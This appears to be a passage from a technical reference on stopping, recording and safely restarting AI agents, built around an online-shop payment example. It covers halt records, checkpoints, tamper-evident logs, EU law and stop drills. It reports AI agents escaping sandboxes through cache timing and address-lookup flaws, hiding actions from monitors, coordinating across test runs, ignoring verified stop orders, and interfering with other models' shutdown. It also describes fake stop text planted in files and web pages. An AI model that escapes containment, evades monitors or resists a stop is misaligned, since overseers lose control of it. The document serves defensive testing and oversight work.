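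| Delegated and scheduled work | Invoice-checking helper stopped, reminder emails for 09:00 disabled | Proposal |
| Outside changes | $8,400 paid to two suppliers, $2,000 set aside for the fourth | Article 12 in part, as for tool calls |
| Custody | Who copied the evidence, when, and who has opened it since | Proposal |
| Restart | Conditions still to meet, and who may approve | Proposal |

Filling in the record shows the shop's staff that they still have to revoke the database login and find out what happened to the third payment. They can't give a final interruption latency until they know what happened to that payment.

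The exact versions matter because a developer can update a hosted model without changing its name. If the shop restarts with a different version, the agent may behave differently for reasons unrelated to the repair. A fault like the one in Joshi's Ctrl-C test may also exist in only some releases of a harness.

Staff can't recreate the agent's context and decisions by running the job again. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) restored agents to a saved point and repeated the work that followed. In about 68% of 1,735 test runs, the repeat differed in a way that could affect the task's outcome. The original text and tool results are therefore the only reliable evidence of what the agent was working from.

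The saved text also needs exact times and names. In their runs, Wu and colleagues counted 1,357 expressions whose meaning depended on context, including 222 uses of "now" and 178 of "current state". An instruction to pay the invoices due "today" selects different invoices if the agent resumes tomorrow. The harness can prevent this by saving the date alongside the instruction.

The record should identify each credential by a name or number and never include the secret itself. Otherwise, anyone who can read the record can use the shop's payment account.

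### Saving evidence without delaying the stop

RFC 3227, a guide that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2002 for collecting evidence after computer break-ins, advises investigators to start with whatever will disappear soonest. Its list runs from the processor and memory, through temporary files and disks, to remote logs and archives. A similar order for an agent would be:

1. the context, open sessions and running programs, which exist only in memory
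2. messages and tasks waiting in queues
3. temporary files in the sandbox, which many systems delete when the sandbox closes
4. the harness's logs and the files on disk
5. records held by the model's developer, the payment company and other services, which the shop may have to request before they expire.

The guide also tells investigators to collect evidence before analysing it, note how far each computer's clock differs from standard time, and not trust the programs on the affected machine. The last warning also applies to harnesses, as Joshi's Ctrl-C test showed.

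RFC 3227 also advises against shutting a machine down until the evidence is safe, which conflicts with a fast stop. Copying 64 gigabytes of memory at one gigabyte a second would take about a minute. If the shop's refund agent kept working during the copy, the shop could lose $500 at the rate worked out earlier.

The operator can usually avoid this choice by freezing the machine instead of switching it off. The operator revokes the agent's credentials, pauses the virtual machine, copies its memory and files, and only then ends its programs. E2B, a service that runs agents in cloud sandboxes, can take such a copy. According to Wu and colleagues, it briefly pauses the sandbox while saving the files, memory and running programs.

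According to the guide, an intruder may have left a program that wipes the evidence when it detects a lost network connection, much like the tasks in Lu's design that start when a signal stops. Pausing the whole machine before cutting the network also freezes this program, but a trigger on another machine would still work.

The copy is dangerous because it may hold valid credentials and half-finished commands. Opening it can restart the saved programs, so investigators should open it only on a machine with no network connection.

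If nobody can freeze the system, or the agent is already copying itself elsewhere, the operator should stop it at once and accept the loss of evidence. The loss will be smaller if the harness has been logging every tool call to a separate machine before carrying it out, since the stop then destroys only what was still in memory.

Ordinary checkpoints are a poor substitute for these records. Hermes, a general-purpose agent in Wu and colleagues' study, by default keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project and leaves files larger than 10 megabytes out of them. On a long job, it may have deleted the checkpoint investigators need.

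### A consistent picture across several machines

A record compiled from several machines can be wrong even if each machine's part is accurate. Suppose the shop has 100 refunds left, 60 with the main agent and 40 with the German helper. The main agent then passes ten of its refunds to the helper. If staff copy the main agent's list before the transfer and the helper's list after it, the record shows 60 + 50 = 110 refunds, and ten customers may get their money twice. If they copy the helper's list before the transfer and the main agent's list after it, the record shows 50 + 40 = 90, and ten customers may get nothing.

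*Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) describes a way to record the state of a distributed system while its machines keep working. One program saves its own state and then sends a message called a marker over each of its outgoing connections. Every other program does the same when it receives its first marker. After saving its state, each program also saves any message that arrives over a connection before that connection's marker, because those messages were in transit when the snapshot was taken.

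Suppose the German helper starts the snapshot. It saves its 40 refunds and sends a marker to the main agent. Before the marker arrives, the main agent passes ten refunds to the helper and has 50 left. When the main agent receives the marker, it saves those 50 and sends a marker back. The ten refunds reach the helper before the returning marker, so the helper saves them as in transit. The snapshot contains 50 + 40 + 10 = 100 refunds.

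The result may not match what all the machines held at any single instant, but it is a state the system could have passed through. Wu and colleagues use the same idea to define a consistent checkpoint. A checkpoint that includes an event must also include the earlier events that caused that event, at least in the programs the checkpoint covers.

This method needs connections that deliver every message in order, and programs that are still running and will pass on markers. It won't work on an agent that has crashed or one that staff don't trust, and the payment company's computers won't pass on markers. For a shop with a few machines, it is simpler to freeze them all and compare each machine's list of sent messages with the receiver's list. Markers are more useful for saving consistent checkpoints during normal work, so that one is available when somebody orders a stop.

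### Logs that reveal tampering

An agent that can access its own logs might change them. One defence is to store in each entry a hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and changing the data almost always changes the code. If someone alters entry 40, its hash will no longer match the one stored in entry 41.

An intruder who controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate every later hash. To guard against this, the logging program can send the latest hash to an independent machine or another organisation, say once a minute. An intruder can then rewrite or delete entries without being caught only if they were written after the last hash was sent.

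A hash chain can't reveal an action that never reached the log. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in 2026 found a weakness that OpenAI's agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Investigators therefore need to compare the log with records the agent couldn't influence. If a payment appears in the payment company's records but not in the shop's log, the log is incomplete.

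Logging can also weaken containment. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI closed many of the connections between its research systems and the internet but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. OpenAI's test agents later gained limited internet access through vulnerabilities they found in almost all of these services.

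A one-way link would reduce this risk, because log entries could leave the sandbox but nothing could come back. The sender then gets no confirmation that an entry arrived, so the entries need sequence numbers to reveal gaps. An agent could also hide data in the text of its log messages, so the machine that receives them shouldn't have internet access either.

### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after it goes on sale and oversee its use. The Act specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who checked the result.

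Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Other EU or national laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

Keeping logs for six months may be enough to find a problem, but it leaves little time to investigate it. Anthropic's disclosure in late July, for example, covered tests going back to April. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, according to The Straits Times. Such a review can cover only periods for which the company still has logs.

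Article 73 comes closest to a rule on preserving evidence. It requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities. These are incidents that cause:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider generally has up to 15 days after learning of the incident to report it, but only ten days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider must then investigate, but it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause without first informing the authorities.

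This rule protects the system from changes during the investigation, but it doesn't require anyone to save the agent's memory, context or unfinished actions when it stops. It also applies to the provider, but the deployer may have the most useful logs. A provider that wants to repair a fault quickly can inform the authorities and keep an untouched copy of the faulty version.

The Digital Omnibus postponed Articles 12, 19 and 26 and the other high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Article 73 is in a separate chapter but covers only high-risk systems. The postponement appears to include the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 will probably have little effect before December 2027. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to document and report serious incidents, but it doesn't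 list what they must save either.

In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve a model's weights and telemetry, but only after an emergency order.

### The privacy cost of full records

A complete halt record may contain a lot of personal information. The refund agent's context could include thousands of customers' names, addresses and purchases, most of them irrelevant to the fault. EU data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. RFC 3227 also warns investigators against showing information to people who wouldn't normally have access to it.

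The shop can keep two sets of records. The routine log would contain times, tool names, request identifiers and results, with a code in place of each customer's name. The full context would go into an encrypted store, and the shop would delete it after a few weeks. If somebody orders a stop, the shop would instead keep the relevant part until the investigation ends and log everyone who opens it.

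Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain. One way to avoid this is to encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and calculate the hashes from the encrypted text. To delete a customer's data, the shop destroys the key. The encrypted text becomes unreadable but stays in place, so the chain remains intact.

### What a checkpoint brings back

A halt record helps people understand what happened, while a checkpoint is a saved state from which the software can resume. Wu and colleagues examined 12 systems that save and restore agents and grouped them by what each mainly restores.

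| What it restores | Systems | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The agent software's own records, such as the conversation, finished tasks and pending steps | LangGraph, CrewAI, LlamaIndex Workflows, Google ADK, Microsoft Agent Framework | Files and running programs |
| Project files | Hermes, Cline, Gemini CLI, Claude Code | Running programs, files elsewhere and, in some systems, part of the conversation |
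| A whole computing environment, with its files, memory and running programs | E2B, CRAB, DeltaBox | Agent records stored outside that environment |

Restoring a saved state, like restoring a training checkpoint, generally cannot undo changes to the outside world, even if the saved state covers the whole machine. If a shop's agent has paid two of five invoices and the shop returns it to a checkpoint from before the first payment, the agent's records will show all five as unpaid.

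Wu and colleagues tested five of the systems on 347 tasks each, restoring a randomly chosen checkpoint each time. In 67% of the runs, the checkpoint left out something that the resumed agent needed and that had since changed. In 28%, the restored parts came from different points in the job. An agent might have a record that its tests passed, but an older version of the code that it had never tested. All of these mismatches occurred in Hermes and Cline, which can restore files without fully restoring the matching conversation. E2B had neither problem within its own sandbox.

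Wu and colleagues counted any difference that could change the outcome of the task, whether or not it would have hurt anyone, so these rates don't measure actual harm. The results also don't rank the five systems by safety, because the systems save checkpoints at different moments.

Only 2.3% of the runs had outside effects that the restored agent had no record of, mostly because few of the tasks used outside services. Wu and colleagues therefore built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed other resources. They caused a failure between each action and the saving of its result. Recovery went wrong in 90 of the 96 cases when the software acted before saving, and in 93 when it saved before acting. Acting first can lead to a second payment, while saving first can mark a payment as complete when it never went out.

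Changing the order doesn't help because a crash can always happen between the two steps. The harness should instead make one entry before it pays and another after the payment company confirms. If only the first entry exists after a crash, the harness treats the payment as unconfirmed and looks it up by its request identifier.

Attackers can exploit these gaps. In three demonstrations, Wu and colleagues used an ordinary recovery, without altering the checkpoint, to make a genuine approval or safety check apply to something that nobody had approved or checked. A resumed agent should therefore request approval again for any sensitive step and repeat any check if what it covered may have changed.

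### Resuming with different instructions

After a stop, people often want an agent to continue but do something differently. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents handle this. Six models received incomplete, mistaken or overly detailed instructions for 165 tasks on simulated websites, including an online shop and a map service. A second message, usually sent 60% of the way through the task, added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail.

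When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 44% and Mistral Large 3 less than a quarter. Most of the successes came within ten actions of the message. After a correction, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 89 of the 165 tasks, compared with 4 without one.

Some failures came from work the agent had already done. In one task, an agent was comparing the walking and driving times to a university when the user told it where the journey should start. In the failed run, the agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the map's search box, so its answer was for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changed the starting point and recalculated both times.

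The same mistake could happen in the payment run. If the shop restarts the agent with an order to skip the forged invoice, the agent might acknowledge the order but still send a batch file it prepared earlier that includes the invoice. The person restarting the agent should discard such prepared work or check it against the new instructions.

Agents also use more computation after a message that changes the task, especially on tasks they fail with or without it. After an added requirement, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced about 1,700 more tokens per task on average, and about 2,600 more on tasks it failed either way. Claude Opus 4.5 produced only about 140 more on average.

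These results show how agents adapt to changed instructions, but not whether they obey a stop, because every message in the test contained information the agent needed. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Clearing a stop without restarting the system

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machines, separates resetting a stop from restarting the machine. The stop must stay in force until a person resets it by hand, and the reset may only permit a restart, so a worker who releases the stop button can't start the machine while somebody's hand is still inside.

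The standard doesn't cover software agents, but many agent systems would break an equivalent rule. Supervisor software may restart a harness as soon as somebody clears the stop setting, and a timed pause ends by itself. If agents use short-lived credentials, every waiting agent gets its access back when the renewal service starts working again, which is convenient after an ordinary fault but dangerous after a stop order.

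To follow the rule, the shop would save the stop order somewhere that survives a restart, and both the supervisor and the renewal service would check it before doing anything. Clearing the order would let a person start the agent but wouldn't start it automatically. If two people had ordered stops for different reasons, both orders would have to be cleared before anyone could start the agent.

### Who may authorise a restart

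It makes sense to let more people stop a system than restart it, because a mistaken restart can repeat the original harm, while a mistaken stop usually just delays the work. But if restarting is slow and difficult, staff will hesitate to stop anything. The approval needed should depend on why the system stopped. After a false alarm, the person on call could restart it alone. After a suspected fraud, a second person should agree, preferably someone who isn't responsible for finishing the job on time. After a sandbox escape, the company should involve someone outside the team that built the sandbox.

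For the payment run, those people could require the following evidence before the restart:

- The payment company's records show no requests from the old credential since the shop revoked it.
- The third payment has settled, failed or been cancelled.
- Staff have checked the other invoices for the same forgery.
- The repaired agent, working in a test account, holds back a copy of the forged invoice.
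- The new credential works only for suppliers that staff have verified.

The test with the copied invoice matters most because it recreates the failure that led to the stop. Even if the system passes, a person should approve the first few live payments before they go out, in case the repair works only on that invoice.

There is little law on what to record at a halt or when to resume. Perez calls the staged return of Claude Fable 5 a structured reopening, a step that current rules on stopping AI barely cover.

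### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI paused and resumed parts of its research several times between July and October 2026. Because it published its reasons, these pauses are the best-documented examples of how an AI company decides to resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the earlier ones.

| What OpenAI paused | What it said it would do before resuming | Outcome |
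|---|---|---|
| Research use of frontier models that could run code or reach the internet, after the Hugging Face attack | Review each workload separately | Some resumed under new controls, but many involving Astra were still paused on 18 August |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Strengthen and attack-test the research environments, and monitor more activity | Resumed after two weeks |
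| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Train and test on a smaller scale, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment | Still on hold on 18 August; OpenAI later said it had restarted on 28 August |
| Frontier training, after an escape on 20 September | Strengthen containment | Resumed on 1 October without live internet access |

OpenAI reviewed workloads one at a time, which let it prioritize safety research when it moved work to the new environments. The wider monitoring added roughly 20% to the inference computing that OpenAI monitored. The August conditions were described only in general terms, with no number of tests to pass or level of alignment to reach, so outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI had met the conditions.

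The September pause began after a model got out of the "offline world", a stored copy of parts of the web that OpenAI had built so agents could learn to browse without touching real sites. The model exploited a mistake in the system that looks up internet addresses and reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI then set teams of agents to look for weaknesses in its research environments, according to its 23 October statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

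Those agents found many weaknesses. They escaped from virtual machines, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across boundaries meant to separate them. One method was to change data in a processor's cache and time how long it took to load. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming training, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

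OpenAI said its agents hadn't found a route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. This evidence for restarting doesn't rule out escapes that are difficult or that the monitors would catch. Detecting an escape helps only if somebody stops the agents in time, so the improvements to the shutdown systems are part of the case for restarting.

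The October restart was still much better supported than the 7 July restart of the hacking tests, after which agents reached the internet again within a day. Before restarting in October, OpenAI had its most capable hacking models attack the repaired system, much as the shop would test its agent with a copy of the forged invoice. But OpenAI ran these tests itself, and METR and Redwood said on 22 October that they hadn't verified OpenAI's repairs for the weaknesses found in their separate review.

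OpenAI has also begun to formalise these decisions. During the September pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration and acknowledges that it is hard to be as rigorous about AI models. It now includes large-scale attack testing in the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can proceed.

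As of 18 November, frontier training was continuing without live internet access, and OpenAI was still holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Neither body is as independent of OpenAI as an outside regulator would be.

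OpenAI plans to keep live internet access out of training until better safeguards justify restoring it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, it hasn't said what those safeguards would be. Setting the conditions now would make the decision easier to check later, because OpenAI couldn't adjust them to fit the safeguards it had built.

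## How to test that a stop works

A stop drill tests whether people can halt agents that are busy working. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls this a stand-down drill: the organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it has lost access to every system and stopped all activity. The article argues that organisations should run the drill before giving agents any access, and with the agents working as a team. A containment test checks whether agents can get out, as when OpenAI had its own models attack the repaired research environments before it resumed training in October.

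A stop drill can pass because the model obeys the order to stop, even when credential revocation is broken. To test the stop mechanism alone, the operator can replace the model with a simple script that ignores every order and keeps requesting tools. If the system still stops, the mechanism must have stopped it. The script also costs almost nothing to run and behaves the same way each time, which makes failures easier to reproduce.

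### A drill at the online shop

The procedure below is a proposal that combines Lu's design for coordinated shutdown with the failures described earlier.

The shop first tests each stopping point separately. A drill that tests revoking the payment credential should leave the harness running, because shutting it down would stop refunds even if the revocation had failed. Once each point works, the shop tests them all together as a full stop.

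An idle agent would pass any drill, so the shop next gives the system work that could continue after the agent stops. All refunds go to a dummy payment service.

| Planted work | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| A 30-second command, already running | The harness reports the command as aborted while it continues |
| A background program copying customer records | The stop reaches only the harness |
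| A helper agent issuing refunds | The order doesn't reach other agents |
| A batch of refunds due in ten minutes | Nobody disables the timer |
| A refund accepted but not yet paid | The halt record gives the wrong state |
| A program that starts work when the agent goes silent | The controller ends the agent before disabling the trigger |

The order to stop should come at a random moment. Testers who choose the moment tend to pick a quiet one between tasks and miss faults that appear during a payment. For the supplier payments described earlier, a random stop had a one in five chance of leaving a payment unconfirmed, so the shop would need 14 drills for a 95% chance of seeing that case. If the drill is also meant to test the staff, they shouldn't know the time either, though one manager should know and be able to call it off.

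An observer outside the system, such as Lu's independent verifier, then checks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. The agents and the software carrying out the shutdown must not be able to change the verifier's criteria or records. The verifier can be a simple program, because checking whether a process has ended is much easier than doing the agent's job. It should also test the controls, for example by sending the shop's payment service a refund request with the revoked credential and confirming that the service rejects it.

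Scheduling the test job only ten minutes ahead keeps the drill short, because the verifier has to keep running until after the last timer is due. Testers can also move the test system's clock forward, as long as every part of the system uses that clock.

Next, someone who didn't run the drill reads the halt record and says what happened to each piece of planted work. The testers can check every answer because they planted the work and have the dummy service's log. They should also time this step. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, asks security teams how long they would need to produce one coherent timeline after an incident that generated three months' worth of evidence in a weekend.

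Finally, the shop restores service. Lu requires a checked configuration and a review of any saved state that the restarted system will reuse. The drill ends when the remaining refunds have gone through and the dummy service's log shows each one exactly once.

### Drills with something broken

Real emergencies often involve a second failure, so some drills should include one.

| Condition | How to create it | What should happen |
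|---|---|---|
| Lost order | Block the message to one helper | The missing acknowledgement raises an alarm, and the helper loses access when its credential expires |
| Lost acknowledgement | Deliver the order but block the reply | The operator sends the order again, and the repeat does no harm |
| Failed control server | Switch it off just before the order | Agents lose access as their credentials expire, and the server applies the order when it returns, before renewing anything |
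| Many agents at once | Run hundreds, with some launching others during the stop | Every agent stops, including those that started during the stop |
| Absent operator | Have the person on call ignore the alarm | The alarm goes to a second person, and the system pauses itself if nobody answers |

Some harnesses are designed to make a group of agents easier to stop. In the coding system that *Sema Code* (2026) describes, the main agent and all its helpers share one abort signal, and helpers can't start helpers of their own. A drill of such a system should check that the signal also ends programs the helpers have launched.

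Agents that communicate can behave differently from agents tested alone. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, one of the agents attacking Hugging Face reasoned that it should continue because its peers were. The foundation also describes AISI tests in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. Stopping one run may therefore leave an agent elsewhere that can take over its work, so the observer should also look for such agents.

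Testers can easily overlook the case where the operator is absent, because companies usually schedule drills when staff are at work. SANS asks organisations whether anyone would get a call within the hour on a Saturday, how long it would take to replace every credential, and when they last did so "for real rather than on paper".

### Deciding what counts as a pass

The shop should set its pass criteria before the drill, or it may be tempted to accept whatever happened. It can base the time limit on the loss it is willing to bear. In the earlier example, the shop could afford to lose $500 before the refunds stopped, which left ten seconds for the stop itself after detection and decision. At 1,000 refunds an hour, up to three could go out in those ten seconds.

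| Measure | Full stop in normal conditions | Full stop with the control server down |
|---|---|---|
| Last new refund | Within 10 seconds | Within 60 seconds |
| Refunds sent after the order | At most 3 | At most 17 |
| Last effect of any kind | Within 10 seconds | Within 10 minutes, with staff ending programs by hand |
| Irreversible actions after the order | None | None |
| Planted work in the halt record | Every item, in the correct state | Every item, in the correct state |
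| Unrelated agents interrupted | None | Only those that depend on the same server |
| Refunds lost or repeated after the restart | None | None |

These limits are illustrative. If the control server is down, the shop must wait for 60-second credentials to expire, so it could lose about $920 instead of $500. It can accept that loss for a rare double failure or use credentials that expire sooner.

In the halt record, "unconfirmed" is a correct entry if nobody could have known the result at that point. Recording a refund as "cancelled" when it later went out is a failure, even if the rest of the drill went well.

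A stop should also leave other work alone, because staff will hesitate to use one that halts everything. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) placed text in web pages to make malicious browsing agents halt, then showed the same text to an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for 250 harmless tasks. Without the text, this agent completed 79% of the tasks. The most effective text halted 53% of the malicious runs, but the harmless agent then completed only 0.8% of its tasks. Another text halted 50% of the malicious runs and left 22% of the harmless tasks completed, so a test that counted only halts would have favored the first text even though it stopped nearly all the harmless work.

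A more selective stop is possible. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) reports that its enforcement system wrongly halted 4 of 250 harmless runs, or 1.6%. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.4% and 4%.

### What a run of successful drills proves

If a stop fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent drills all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1%, 300 drills would all succeed about 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). After 300 drills without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of drills approximates this upper limit when none of them fail.

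| Drills, all successful | Highest failure rate consistent with the result, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row applies to several of Joshi's tests, which had three runs each. A single failure raises the total number of drills needed to claim the same 1% limit to 473, and a second raises it to 628. Testers should choose the number in advance, because someone who keeps adding drills until the figures look good will eventually get good figures by luck.

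The limit applies only to conditions like those in the drills. If a stop always fails when the control server is down, but the server is down in only one stop out of a thousand, 300 random drills have about a 74% chance of missing the fault. Switching the server off for a drill would reveal the fault the first time. If the shop splits 300 drills equally among five conditions, it can claim a limit of about 5% for each.

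The drills must also be independent. Sending one stop order to 300 agents tests the stop service only once, because if the service failed, none of the 300 would receive the order. 300 drills on one machine in one afternoon can't reveal a fault that occurs only when a security certificate expires at the end of the month.

Automated drills are quick enough to run in these numbers. If each takes five minutes, 300 take 25 hours on one test system, or about three hours on eight. Drills that involve people are much less frequent. A company that ran a surprise drill for its on-call staff once a month would have 12 results after a year, and even 12 successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 22%. The human part of a stop will always be the least well tested, which is a good reason to have an automatic pause as a backup.

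Testing can't establish the reliability that very large groups of agents need. For a group of 700, the limit worked out earlier was one missed stop order in about 70,000. Showing that at 95% confidence would take about 210,000 successful stops in a row. Adding a second, independent stopping method is a more realistic way to reach that reliability.

### Whether the model obeys

A separate kind of test checks whether a model stops when told to. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that works with any recording of an agent's work. The recording is cut at some point and a request to stop is inserted, to see how a model responds. The model can stop, ask for a delay, refuse, or check the request's digital signature, which shows whether it came from the authorised operator.

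The study covered seven models and 50 tasks from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified, which contains bugs from real software projects; Terminal-Bench 2, which contains command-line tasks; and SWE-chat, which contains recordings of developers working with coding agents. Biyani and colleagues inserted six different requests at ten points in each task, for a total of 63,000 tests. The requests included a plain order to stop and a warning that the agent had nearly used up its computing budget.

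The models failed to comply most often on Terminal-Bench 2, in 3.6% of tests, compared with 1.4% on SWE-chat and 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified. The table shows how much the models differed on Terminal-Bench 2. Its last column comes from a separate test, in which Biyani and colleagues hid a fake order to halt in files and query results that the agent read. The models couldn't check signatures in that test, so the right response was to keep working.

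| Model | Didn't comply, signature check available | Didn't comply, no signature check | Stopped for a fake order, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

When models had no way to check where a stop order came from, those that stopped most readily for genuine orders also tended to stop most readily for fake ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for most of the fake orders, while Qwen ignored all of them and nearly half of the genuine ones.

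On SWE-chat, 61% of the failures to comply came after the model had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine. Some models wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. Kimi K3 took the budget warning as a reason to hurry and apply its fix before the budget ran out.

Most models that failed to comply on the two benchmarks issued the next command without any refusal message, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would have missed most failures there.

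Four of the models had no failures in 3,000 tests each on SWE-chat, but those tests came from only 50 recorded sessions and weren't independent. If we count each session once, the result is consistent with failures in up to 6% of similar sessions. The usual formula would put the failure rate below 0.1%, because it treats all 3,000 tests as independent.

Biyani and colleagues also checked how easily a model could recognise the tests as tests, since doing so may improve its behaviour. They had two other models estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The average was at least 0.95 for the two benchmarks but 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 for transcripts from real use. The SWE-chat results are therefore probably the better guide to ordinary behaviour.

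The study's harness blocked the commands that models proposed, and a reply agreeing to stop doesn't prove that any process would have ended. The models also had no chance to prevent the stop order from arriving, and a model that persuaded its operator never to send one would have scored perfectly.

That may partly explain why these rates are so far below the 97% that Schlatter and colleagues recorded in their worst case, where models could tamper with the shutdown mechanism. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) suggests that most of their results for twelve of the thirteen models might be evidence against widespread resistance. Models have also interfered with the shutdown of other models, according to research from two University of California campuses reported in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). Sending a stop order to one agent through another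 is therefore unwise.

These results suggest that most current models usually stop when asked, but not reliably enough to depend on. A failure rate of 0.3% would still leave three or four of 1,200 agents running. The rate can also change more than tenfold with the task, as Qwen's did between SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, so a low rate on one kind of task is a poor predictor of the rate on another.

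A stop should therefore work without the model's consent. The operator can still ask the model first, so that it can stop gracefully, but should cut off its tools and credentials after a few seconds, whatever it replies.

### Attackers, disruption and results that go out of date

One objection to stop mechanisms is that attackers can use them. An attacker who could trigger the shop's stop could halt its refunds at any time. Stopping can also do direct harm. Perez notes that pressing an escalator's stop button without cause can injure riders, because the steps halt at once.

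The shop should protect the stop as carefully as a payment account. A controller outside the model should act only on signed orders, so that text hidden in a file has no effect on it. Each order also needs a number or an expiry time. Otherwise, an attacker could copy a genuine order and send it again a week later. The shop can test this by sending forged, repeated and expired orders. The system passes if nothing stops and staff receive a warning. Forged orders to resume need the same test, since an attacker might prefer to restart an agent that staff had stopped for good reason. The shop should also run a script inside the sandbox that tries to reach the stop controls.

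Strict checks could block a genuine stop order if the operator's key is missing in an emergency. The shop could let any employee on duty pause one agent for ten minutes, and require a signature to pause more agents or pause for longer. If the system also limits how many pauses one account can order, a thief with an employee's password could cause only short delays.

Drills can also interrupt services that customers or other systems depend on. The shop can avoid most of these interruptions by running its 300 automated drills on a copy of the system with dummy services. A copy never matches the real system exactly, so a few drills should run on the live system. The shop could begin with a small share of refunds at a quiet hour. Even if it paused all refunds for ten minutes every month, they would be paused for only two hours a year.

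For something like hospital cooling, the operator should have a replacement running before the drill starts. If the hospital can't switch over safely in a planned drill, it probably couldn't in an emergency either, and it is better to learn that with engineers standing by.

A passed test goes out of date, which is the hardest objection to answer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call one cause configuration drift. An operator may leave the tested model unchanged but add a tool, change a filter or send requests to a different model. They warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

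Testers can deal with this by recording the exact configuration tested with each result and treating the result as expired when a relevant part changes. If the shop updates its harness, its 300 successful harness drills no longer count, but its tests of the payment service's credential checks may still be valid. Since the automated drills take about a day, the shop could repeat them before every major update. Brundage and colleagues recommend scheduling checks according to how quickly things change, with continuous monitoring of settings, a review after each release or incident, and a deeper assessment once or twice a year. Some drift will still go unnoticed, such as when an outside company changes its service without telling anyone.

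### Who should run the tests

The operator is best placed to run frequent drills, because it knows the system and can repeat them after every change. It also has reasons to choose easy conditions, explain away failures and stop testing once it has a good result. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an outside audit of a leading AI developer can provide. The levels cover safety and security in general, so the third column below is this reference's own application of them to stop drills.

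| Level | Length and estimated cost | What the auditor could do about the stop | What could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Read the drill reports and watch a demonstration on one system | Differences between the documents and actual practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, $1 million or more | Repeat a sample of drills, interview on-call staff and confirm that the tested system is the one in use | Faults in systems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud |
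| AAL-3, high | Several years, perhaps several million dollars a year | Choose any system, including internal ones, and monitor changes continuously | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, perhaps several million dollars a year | Order drills at short notice and check the hardware and logs for tampering | Entirely new methods of evasion |

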